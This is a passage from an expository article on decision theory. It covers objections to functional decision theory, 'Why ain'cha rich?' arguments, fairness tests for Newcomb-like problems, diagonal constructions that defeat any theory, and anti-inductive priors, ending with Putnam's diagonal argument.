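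Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the charge of rewarding irrationality begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is rational. In their view, Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". They contrast FDT with an imagined "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. This theory would do very well if a predictor rewarded its followers and punished everyone else, but we would be right to dismiss that success because the theory gives bad advice nearly everywhere else. They think that EDT's advice in the smoking lesion problem discredits it in the same way. FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does, so nobody can dismiss its advice in Newcomb's problem on that ground.

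This is a good reply to anyone who asserts without argument that the predictor rewards irrationality. It is less effective against the six-step version, where step 3 implies that one-boxing is irrational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which includes parts of a referee report on the FDT paper, Schwarz also notes that standard decision theories don't rest only on intuitions about cases. Representation theorems derive the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic requirements on an agent's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem for CDT can be adapted to FDT, but Schwarz doubts it.

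### Equal opportunities

Two-boxers think one-boxers choose badly, so they need to explain why one-boxers are richer. Wells does this in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque one contains $1,000,000 if an observer judged that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue is much richer because of better opportunities, but would have made another $1,000 a month by taking both boxes.

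Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain for a property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then rich because people with E get full boxes. Wells treats "Why ain'cha rich?" as an inference to the best explanation, and denies that EDT's good advice best explains its followers' wealth.

The comparison with eye colour is convincing if E is merely common among one-boxers. An agent without E could then take one box and find it empty, as a brown-eyed agent could in Bluecomb, and the problem would fail the swap test. But E might instead be a reliable sign of the agent's policy, so that every agent whose policy is to take one box has E. The problem would then pass the test. Wells could still say that the agent has no control over E when choosing, but followers of FDT would disagree.

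Wells uses a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities to show that riches can sometimes be evidence of good choices. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free gains $1,000 on average and paying loses $2,000 on average, so the richer agents are the ones who choose better.

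Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent not to pay, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, it tosses another coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

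Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. Paying for the box would then prove that it holds the cheque, so EDT values paying at $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. EDT therefore recommends paying whether the light is on or off. An EDT agent who foresees this will spend $2,000 to avoid looking, then take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free in either case, and gains $1,000 on average.

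Weatherson reports Ahmed's reply that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different evidence about what will happen. At the first stage, the EDT agent expects to follow EDT later, and the CDT agent expects to follow CDT. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one. If that difference makes the comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing fails too.

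To avoid the dispute, Weatherson offers another game. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A predictor, which knows the player's strategy but not the result, then tries to guess how the coin landed. A player who follows EDT says "up" for heads and "down" for tails, which reveals the result, and earns 42 units on average. One version of CDT recommends "up" in both cases, so the predictor has to guess at random and the player averages 127 units.

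That large lead comes from a payoff of 400, which the player can win only if the coin lands heads, yet the two theories differ only about what to say after tails. If the payoff were below 60, EDT would do better than CDT, though each theory's advice would be the same as before. Weatherson concludes only that defenders of EDT can't coherently use "Why ain'cha rich?" against CDT, not that EDT is wrong, and leaves open whether defenders of FDT can use it. The argument ranks theories by how well off an agent would have been adopting them in the first place, which is close to how FDT evaluates choices.

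In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz retells an older example of this kind from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. Given either answer, the Red Sox bet pays better, so EDT recommends it, and the agent loses an average of 70 cents a game. CDT recommends the Yankees bet, which gains an average of 70 cents. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, object that the example is subtly incoherent.

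Schwarz thinks all these comparisons depend on what counts as facing the same choice. Suppose a host offers CDT's followers a five-star menu and EDT's followers a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. CDT's followers eat better, but nobody would call that evidence for CDT. Ahmed counts two agents as facing the same choice if they have the same information, and by that standard one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz counts them as facing the same choice only if everything relevant outside their control is the same, including what is in the opaque box. By that standard two-boxers do better by $1,000. FDT's defenders group situations in some third way, so that an agent who sees a full box and an agent who sees an empty one can count as facing the same problem. Schwarz admits having no neutral argument for any of these standards and concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" always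 begs the question.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to find a better standard through a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer eventually proposes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates over the long run, which can differ from how much it ends up with. This fits two-boxing, since a two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever is already there. One-boxers can still reject the proposal if they think their choice also accounts for the million.

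### Objections from Schwarz and MacAskill

In the referee report, Schwarz also asks what "depends only on the agent's behavior" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it means dependence on what would happen if the agent acted differently, defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but considers it tailored to FDT.

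The swap test avoids this ambiguity because it compares the payoffs of different agents and doesn't depend on what would have happened to any one of them. A two-boxer can agree that Newcomb's problem passes when the predictor simulates the agent. Passing means only that agents with the same policy can expect the same payoff. It doesn't follow that an agent whose policy has a higher expected payoff made a better choice, and Schwarz and Wells reject that claim.

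Schwarz adds that whether FDT does better depends on which people we compare. Suppose someone is already facing ruin and can prevent it by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer is a good enough predictor, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the person has already been blackmailed. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better, though those who would refuse may do better among everyone the blackmailer considered threatening. Schwarz accepts that the second comparison is of some interest, but prefers to compare how agents do once they are in a given situation.

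In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. A CDT agent with the same father would not have children and would have a much better life.

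The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that "FDT does best on fair problems" is a weak claim when nobody has defined that class of problems or shown that it is important. Like Schwarz, he thinks the claim begs the question. Defenders of CDT believe that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so they won't agree that FDT gets more of it there.

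MacAskill doubts that a clear line separates a predictor from a mere correlation. A predictor might know only that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. This looks like a statistical regularity, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. We can imagine making the predictor slightly more sophisticated, step by step, until it fully simulates the agent. FDT's advice has to switch at some step, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a tiny change could make the difference.

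MacAskill also doesn't think there is always a fact about which algorithm something is running. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same thing if people in that country use it for positive numbers. The objection is aimed at FDT, but it also affects the definition of an unfair problem, because an Omega that fines agents for their decision procedure has to choose an interpretation of what their brains or circuits are doing.

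MacAskill's best-known example would remain a problem for FDT even if everyone agreed on a definition of fairness. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if it expected the agent to take Right. The agent can see the bomb, and a note from the predictor says that it expected the agent to take Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking Left, even though this sets off the bomb and burns the agent to death.

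FDT recommends Left because an agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb there and so keeps its $100. Taking Left is the better policy on average across everyone the predictor might have simulated, unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill replies that this agent is not in an average situation, because it knows what each box will bring, and that any acceptable decision theory must then recommend the option with the higher payoff. The example passes the swap test, since the predictor responds only to what the agent would do, so calling it fair doesn't help decide who is right.

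The AI researcher Abram Demski defended FDT's advice in a comment on the critique. Demski thinks that a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that policies should be judged by their expected results from that starting point. MacAskill objected that this would require people to ignore what they learn. Someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus, would have to choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can be "choose whichever I turn out to like", which does better from the starting point than always choosing avocado. That resolves the sandwich example, but in the bomb case the best policy from the starting point still requires the agent to take the box with the bomb in it.

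MacAskill suspects that the two sides are judging different things. In chess, checkmate is the standard for who has won, but players also follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill sees CDT and EDT as standards for whether an act is right, while Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to be asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over its lifetime. MacAskill thinks CDT can answer that question too. It can advise someone to become a person who cooperates, even if it would call some of that person's later acts irrational. But the best procedure depends on what the world is like. MacAskill would not want a daughter to follow FDT if people burned its followers at the stake.

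## Why no decision procedure comes first in every problem

A decision problem can penalise the followers of any theory. FDT, for example, would be a bad theory to follow if people burned its followers. In a problem called Discrimination, Omega offers the two boxes from Newcomb's problem and checks which theory the agent follows. It leaves the opaque box empty for followers of one particular theory and puts $1,000,000 in it for everyone else. Followers of that theory can't get more than $1,000, whatever they choose.

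So no theory does at least as well as every other in all problems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and hope for a best theory only in fair problems. But a fair problem can also single out a theory. The contributor drnickbone, who invented the Discrimination case, argued this in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### Simulating a named theory

The post is about timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT that also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In Problem 1, Omega offers the usual two boxes and says it has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same offer. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. Omega doesn't say which choice the simulated agent made.

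A TDT agent reasons that the simulation ran the same procedure and so made the same choice. If it takes both boxes, the simulated agent did too, and there is only $1,000 to collect. It therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and EDT can work out that the opaque box is full, so they take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the other box held just under $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, they would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

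Problem 1 passes the swap test. Omega fills the boxes the same way for everyone, and any two players who make the same choice get the same money. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that the predictor put less money in front of them, but a TDT agent in Problem 1 has the same two full boxes as everyone else and leaves $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky's advice to Rachel, to make the choice she envies, doesn't help here. If TDT agents took both boxes, the simulated agent would have taken both too, and TDT agents would get only $1,000.

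The post also discusses whether a TDT agent that expected Problem 1 would want to turn itself into a CDT agent. It wouldn't if the simulated agent could do the same. The simulated agent would also convert and take both boxes, so Omega would leave the opaque box empty.

One commenter objected that TDT agents don't face the same problem as everyone else, because only they have to consider whether they are the simulation. Another suggested exploiting this with two programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a code comment giving the program's name. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can rule out being the simulation and safely take both boxes.

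drnickbone saw two difficulties with this. The first concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. TDT agents are supposed to cooperate with each other there because they expect to choose alike. If a different name in the code were enough to make Bob treat Alice as a stranger, they would both defect. Bob's defender answered that the prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, since each program sees a copy of itself under another name, whereas in Problem 1 only Alice sees its own exact code. The second difficulty is harder to avoid. Alice still gets less than Bob, and Omega can simulate any other version of TDT instead.

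A further variant doesn't single out either theory. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent, and fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes only that box. The table shows the average winnings for followers of each theory.

| | Other theory's followers take one box | Other theory's followers take both |
|---|---|---|
| This theory's followers take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
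| This theory's followers take both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends one box and CDT recommends both, so TDT's followers average $500,000 and CDT's average $501,000. Yet whatever the other theory recommends, each would earn its followers $499,000 more by recommending one box instead of both. A commenter concluded that CDT makes a stupid mistake here that costs its own followers less than it costs TDT's. In such problems, the recommendation that earns a theory's followers the most can still leave them with less than another theory's followers. If TDT recommended both boxes too, its followers would no longer be behind, but everyone would get $1,000.

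### Ten boxes

A TDT agent does much worse in Problem 2. Omega presents ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the player may take only one box. Omega has simulated a TDT agent in this situation many times and put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega chose the one with the lowest number.

The TDT agent's probabilities of taking each of the ten boxes add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 10%. The agent does best by choosing at random, with a 10% chance for each box. All ten boxes then tie for least likely, so the money goes in box 1, and the agent finds it one time in ten. A CDT agent that works this out takes box 1 and wins every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent would win one time in a thousand and the CDT agent would still always win.

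Randomising is usually a good defence against a predictor. Suppose there are two boxes and Omega puts $100 in the one that a simulation of the player didn't take. A player who always chooses the same box gets nothing, while one who tosses a coin gets $50 on average. No rival can expect more than the coin-tosser, because the money is equally likely to be in either box.

The tie-breaking rule defeats this defence in Problem 2, because it makes the money's location predictable when the agent is as unpredictable as possible. If Omega broke ties at random, everyone would have a 10% chance of finding the money. The rival would also lose its advantage if Omega had to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of simulations, since chance differences would then decide which box looked least popular. Omega could avoid this by looking for a proof in the agent's code that the probabilities are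 equal, or by treating small differences as ties. Problem 2 therefore depends on Omega breaking ties predictably and having a way to identify them.

### A game that beats any theory

A simpler game doesn't depend on ties. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing $2,000 or nothing. The player may take only one. The opaque box is empty if a certain theory, X, permits taking it, and otherwise it contains $2,000. The player knows this rule. There are three possibilities:

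- X permits only the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000, but the opaque box is full, so a rival can take it and get $2,000.
- X permits only the opaque box. It is empty, so X's followers get nothing and a rival can get $1,000.
- X permits either box, perhaps with some rule for choosing at random. The opaque box is again empty, so a rival that always takes the transparent box gets at least as much as any follower of X, and more than one who might take the opaque box.

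This is a diagonal construction, meaning a problem built from a given agent or predictor so that whatever it outputs is wrong. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, the rule for filling the box can take the prior into account. If someone patches X to handle this game, the same construction produces another game that the patched theory fails. X can avoid this only by permitting nothing, which Skalse doesn't count as satisfactory advice.

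Whoever fills the box in this game has to compute what X permits, which must be possible if anyone can follow X. They don't need to predict the player or know which theory the player follows. The boxes are also the same for everyone, so followers of X can't complain that their rivals had better opportunities.

The rule for filling the box depends on X's advice about the game, and the game depends on the rule, so the game may not be well defined. However, a similar result holds in provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what a set of axioms can prove. There, problems and theories are formulas that can refer to each other, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that each theory gives definite advice on each problem. A problem is fair if agents that act alike always get the same outcome. For every theory in this setting, there is a fair problem that gives the best outcome to agents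 that go against the theory's advice and the second-best outcome to those that follow it.

*How can we compare decision theories?* mentions a parallel in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players meet repeatedly. No strategy gets the best possible payoff against every opponent. Cooperating in the first round is a mistake against someone who always defects, but defecting in the first round of a long game is a mistake against someone who cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. An opponent's strategy can therefore have the same effect as Omega without any prediction.

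One reply Skalse considers is that the game is unfair, but it is hard to say why, since a better choice is available and the payoff depends only on which box the player takes. Another is that X's followers and their rivals aren't facing the same problem. The boxes and everything the players observe are the same, but followers of X who know their own theory assign different probabilities to what is in the opaque box than their rivals do. This reply may work, but it would also imply that Newcomb's problem is not the same problem for CDT and EDT agents who know their own theories, since their beliefs differ there too.

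The remaining reply is that X can give the right advice even though a rival gets more. X should recommend the transparent box, because its followers get $1,000 that way and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But the rival who takes the opaque box doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. The right choice would then depend on which theory the player already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two players face different problems.

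### The Prejudiced Omega

In another online discussion, participants tried to refute the idea of a best theory with what they called the Prejudiced Omega Problem. Suppose an agent called BestDecisionAgent follows the supposedly best theory. Omega offers every agent a choice between $1 and a prize. The prize is $100 if Omega thinks the agent acts differently from BestDecisionAgent in a simulated test of rationality, and $2 if Omega thinks it acts the same. BestDecisionAgent seems bound to get $2, while some other agent gets $100.

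The participants disagreed about the answer because they had different tests in mind. One took the test to be the game itself, with Omega simulating BestDecisionAgent making the same choice. The prize is then worth $100 if the simulation takes the $1, and $2 if it takes the prize.

BestDecisionAgent can then do better by choosing at random. Let *p* be its probability of taking the $1. The simulation takes the $1 with the same probability, so the prize is worth 100*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, and BestDecisionAgent can expect:

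*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (100*p* + 2(1 − *p*)) = 2 + 97*p* − 98*p*²

This is highest, at about $26, when *p* is 97/196, or about 49.5%. Omega doesn't simulate the rival, so the rival can take the prize every time, which gives it an expected $50.50 at this value of *p*.

If BestDecisionAgent always took the prize, its simulation would too, so the prize would always be worth $2 and nobody could get more than that. But BestDecisionAgent would give up about $24 just to avoid coming second. An agent that only wants money should accept that the rival will get more.

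In the version of the game its proposer intended, the test was a separate problem that Omega had already used to decide whether an agent's prize would be $2 or $100. BestDecisionAgent then gets $2 and can't improve on this by choosing at random. But this version is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because two agents that both take the prize can get different amounts because of what they do elsewhere. The rival may also have done worse in the test itself. Whether its behaviour earns more overall depends on which other problems it faces, so BestDecisionAgent could still have the highest expected lifetime earnings.

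### Changing the definition of fairness

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. In a footnote, they suggest comparing an FDT agent's result in this game with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of the CDT agent. They admit that they don't know how to convert a problem aimed at one theory into a matching problem aimed at another "in a reasonably principled and general way".

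Problem 1 is easy to convert. If Omega simulates a CDT agent instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and the real CDT agent gets only $1,000, whereas a TDT agent gets $1,000,000 in the version aimed at TDT. In Problem 2, no theory can give its followers more than a 10% chance of winning in the version aimed at itself. A CDT agent may not reach a decision, because it wants the box that a CDT agent is least likely to take.

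CDT's defenders have a reason to reject this method. When Omega simulates each player's own theory, Problem 1 becomes Newcomb's problem, and CDT's defenders already deny that one-boxers' winnings there show that they chose well. The method also fails in the version with the coin toss. Omega is equally likely to simulate either theory, so swapping the theories' names doesn't change the problem, yet CDT's followers still get $1,000 more.

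A rule that instead declares a problem unfair whenever it contains a simulation of a particular theory would be hard to apply, because Omega needn't mention any theory by name. It could pick a program at random from a large collection, some of which happen to follow TDT, or use a program that looks different but always gives the same answers. No general method can tell whether two arbitrary programs always give the same answers. The rule would also exclude too much. A player in an ordinary game may know that the opponent follows CDT and work out what the opponent will do. The opponent is then a part of the environment that runs a particular theory, and nobody would call the game unfair for that reason.

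Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. But without a formal definition of fairness, critics can't easily test that claim, because its defenders can dismiss any problem in which FDT loses as intuitively unfair.

### When better prediction hurts

In Problem 1, a rival wins because it can work out what the simulated agent did. Being able to predict others can also be a handicap. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example involving updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that chooses the best policy before taking its observations into account. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing.

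The UDT agent can simulate the person completely. The person knows little about how UDT works but has heard that it predicts very well, and so writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and settle for 1. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, since any larger number would leave it with nothing. The person therefore gets $9 and the agent gets only $1, despite being the better predictor.

The "agent simulates predictor" problem puts the same difficulty into Newcomb's problem. Here the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it understands the agent's theory and knows how much computing power the agent has. The agent can simulate the predictor. The problem then unfolds as follows:

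1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted.
2. The agent now treats the prediction as a known fact that its choice can't affect, and takes both boxes, because that brings $1,000 more.
3. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000.

An agent that took one box without checking the prediction would get $1,000,000, if the predictor could tell it would do so. The extra computing power does harm because of how the agent uses what it learns. A powerful agent could ignore the simulation and take one box anyway, but UDT as it stands gives it no good way to tell when to do that.

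The result also depends on what the agent and the predictor can each prove. In one formal version, the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, so the agent can prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have filled the opaque one. It therefore takes one box and gets the million. When the agent and the predictor swap axioms, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

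It is not clear whether this problem is fair. Two agents might both take one box, but the predictor might understand only one of them because the other's code is too complicated. The problem then fails the swap test. The unfairness may disappear if the game is long enough, because a predictor that sees many earlier rounds can learn an agent's policy from its behaviour, however complicated its code. The agent's payoffs then depend on that policy.

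### What optimality results assume

Some decision theories are provably optimal, but only under assumptions that exclude the diagonal constructions. In provability logic, for every provably fair problem, there is a version of UDT that gets the best outcome any agent could get. This version has extra true axioms, which can simply state the outcome of each action, or a strong enough assumption that the axioms are consistent. But the choice of extra axioms depends on the problem. Adding axioms produces a new agent, and there is another fair problem in which some other agent does better.

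Sjölander proves that a new theory, personal decision theory, is optimal. CDT judges an act by its average effect across a population, while personal decision theory picks the act that the agent believes would give them personally the most utility. If smoking harms most people but an agent knows that it wouldn't harm them, only personal decision theory uses that knowledge. Sjölander measures a theory's performance by the average utility that would result if the whole population were made to follow it.

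By this measure, personal decision theory is optimal if agents have correct beliefs and the theory they follow has no direct causal effect on their utility. The second condition partly defines fairness, since it excludes problems in which Omega checks which theory an agent follows. It may also exclude Newcomb's problem, where an agent's theory can affect the prediction and so the agent's winnings.

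The first condition excludes Skalse's game when X is personal decision theory. If a follower of the theory believes that the opaque box contains $2,000, the theory recommends taking it, but then the box is empty. If the follower believes that the opaque box is empty, the theory recommends taking only the transparent box, but then the opaque box is full. Either way the belief is false, so no follower can have the correct beliefs that the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore compatible with Skalse's argument.

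*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) considers an agent that doesn't know exactly which algorithm it uses to decide, or exactly what information goes into it. The paper proves that no decision system can then be expected to guarantee the choice with the best counterfactual result. In its generalised version of Newcomb's problem, the best choice depends on how much the agent thinks Omega knows. If the agent doesn't believe that Omega knows more about the agent's decision procedure than the agent does, only two-boxing is optimal in the paper's sense.

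Aryal and colleagues had more success with a narrower problem. They tested an infra-Bayesian agent, which allows for uncertainty that it can't express as a single probability distribution and prepares for the worst case. The agent played Newcomb's problem against predictors of varying accuracy, and could choose to take one box with any probability. With their payoffs, one-boxing was best when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, and two-boxing below that. The agent consistently chose the better policy. However, it had full information about the rewards, and the predictor responded to the agent's own policy, not to a simulation of a specific decision theory.

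Many standard learning algorithms can't do even this. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates each action's reward and comes to favour the action with the highest estimate. They proved that such an agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available given that the agent has that policy. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem isn't such a policy. If an agent nearly always takes one box, the predictor nearly always fills the opaque one, so whenever the agent tries taking both it gets an extra $1,000. Its estimates then favour two-boxing, and the predictor stops putting the million in the opaque box.

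## What a world where induction fails would be like

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the coin in the anti-inductive world behaves the same way no matter who is betting. A player who relies on induction does badly there only because their expectations don't match the coin's behaviour.

Either the environment or the agent's prior can cause a mismatch like this. In an anti-inductive environment, patterns tend to break. An agent with an anti-inductive prior, or "anti-inductor", expects patterns to break whether or not they do, so it might expect darkness every morning in a world where the sun rises every day.

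### Reversing Laplace and reversing Occam

The inductive rule in the coin example is Laplace's rule of succession. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives another success a chance of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 11/12. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, the rule assumes that the agent knows nothing relevant except the number of successes and failures, and that the trials are like independent draws from a bag of black and white balls.

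In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky describes two kinds of mind that reverse normal expectations. An anti-Laplacian mind believes that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. The simplest way to build one is to swap the probabilities that Laplace's rule assigns to success and failure. After ten successes in ten trials, the reversed rule assigns another success a probability of 1/12. An anti-Occamian mind believes that simpler theories are less likely to be correct.

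Reversing Laplace's rule and reversing Occam's razor can lead to different predictions. Suppose the record so far is 0101010101. It contains five of each digit, so Laplace's rule and its reverse both give the next digit an even chance of being 0. Someone who favours simple theories will expect the alternation to continue with 0, while an anti-Occamian will distrust the pattern because it is so simple, and may well expect 1.

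The reversed rule does very badly when a pattern holds. Before the first trial, Laplace's rule gives a run of ten successes a probability of 1/11, while the reversed rule gives it 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/11, or about one in 40 million.

### The barrel of slips

An agent can calculate correctly and still expect a pattern to break. Yudkowsky imagines drawing nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker chose the probability of red at random between 0 and 1 and then kept it fixed, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour and nobody puts balls back, seven red and four white remain, so the chance is 7/11. The agent's assumption about the urn therefore determines whether the same draws make red more or less likely.

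Yudkowsky's second example is a barrel of paper slips. Each day, someone draws a slip that determines whether the sun rises, and never puts it back. Suppose the barrel starts with 1,000 slips that read "Yes" and 1,000 that read "No". The chance of a sunrise is 1/2 on the first day. It falls to about 47% after 100 sunrises in a row, when 900 of the remaining 1,900 slips read "Yes", and to zero after 1,000.

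An agent who believes in the barrel is using Bayes' rule correctly, but must be certain of that belief to remain an anti-inductor. A small doubt is enough to make the agent an ordinary learner. Suppose the agent gives a 1% probability to the barrel containing only "Yes" slips. Ten sunrises in a row are certain with that barrel and have a chance of about one in 1,050 with the mixed one. After ten sunrises, the agent should be about 91% confident that every slip reads "Yes", and about 96% confident of another sunrise.

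The barrel also has to be finite. Draws from it are exchangeable, which means that the probability of a series depends only on how many times each result occurs and not on the order. "Yes, Yes, No" is exactly as likely as "No, Yes, Yes". For exchangeable events, there is a limit to how strongly one success can count against another:

1. Take *N* exchangeable events and score each 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let *v* be the variance of each score and *c* the covariance of any two.
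2. The variance of the total score is *Nv* + *N*(*N* − 1)*c*.
3. A variance can't be negative, so *c* is at least −*v*/(*N* − 1), and the correlation *c*/*v* is at least −1/(*N* − 1).

With 2,000 slips, the correlation between any two draws is −1/1,999, the lowest possible for an exchangeable series of that length. As *N* grows, this lower bound approaches zero, so in an infinite exchangeable series no two events can be negatively correlated, and a success can never make another success less likely than it was at the start. This follows from De Finetti's theorem, by which an agent who regards such a series as exchangeable must treat it as independent trials with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Each success is then evidence that the chance is high.

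The reversed version of Laplace's rule can run for ever, so the probability it gives a sequence must depend on the order of the outcomes. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/8, but heads, tails, heads a probability of 1/6. A coin that followed the rule would need some record of its earlier tosses, which the barrel has in the slips that remain.

Anyone who insists on exchangeability can therefore rule out permanent anti-Laplacian expectations. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent decades trying to build an inductive logic, a formal system for working out how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, with exchangeability as its basic postulate. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), he at first regarded such symmetry principles as requirements of rationality. But exchangeability is an assumption about the world. An agent that makes this assumption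 ignores the order of observations, so it will never learn that a sequence alternates.

### How far a prior can favour complexity

Anti-Occamian priors have a different limit. They cannot keep giving more weight to longer hypotheses for ever, because there are infinitely many hypotheses and their probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose one 13-bit hypothesis has a probability of one in 10,000. At most 10,000 hypotheses can be at least that likely, so any hypothesis longer than all of these must be less likely than the 13-bit one. The same argument works for any hypothesis with a probability above zero.

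This defence of Occam's razor is weaker than it may seem. A prior could satisfy the laws of probability while favouring longer hypotheses up to a length that would fill every library on Earth, and shorter ones only beyond that. Someone with this prior would prefer the more complicated of any two theories that people are ever likely to write down.

Such a prior might still make ordinary predictions. Suppose the hypotheses are computer programs, and the computer ignores anything that follows a complete program. Then one in every 1,024 programs of 1,000 bits consists of a given 10-bit program followed by 990 bits of padding. An agent that spread its belief evenly over all 1,000-bit programs would give that short program's predictions a weight of at least 1/1,024, just as if it favoured short programs. A prior therefore makes anti-Occamian predictions only if it penalises simple patterns, however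 long the programs that produce them.

### Building a world against a predictor

So far we have considered the anti-inductor in a world where induction works. To define a world where induction fails, we need to specify which predictions fail there. One exact way is to choose a particular predictor and have the environment contradict its predictions.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Carnap in 1963, which Sterkenburg reconstructs in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam wanted an adequate inductive method to meet two conditions. First, if the data follow any pattern that a computer could generate, the method should, from some point on, give each next instance of the pattern a probability above 1/2. Second, the method should be computable, since otherwise it would hardly count as a method. Putnam proved that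 no method Carnap could define would meet both conditions.

The proof is a diagonal construction, like the games that defeat any given decision theory. For any computable prediction method, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time. The next digit is 0 if the method gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The method therefore never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2. Yet a computer could generate the whole sequence, because the method is computable, so the method has failed to detect a computable pattern.

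Applied to Laplace's rule and its reverse, the construction gives these results:

| Predictor | Probability it gives to 1 at each step | Sequence built against it |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| Reversed rule | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … |

Laplace's rule fails in a world that alternates between two outcomes, even though the pattern is easy to predict, including by an inductive method that takes order into account. The anti-inductor fails in a world where the same thing happens every time. Each sequence defeats one particular predictor rather than induction in general, and a predictor that had the right pattern among its hypotheses would soon learn it. However, some other sequence would defeat that predictor.

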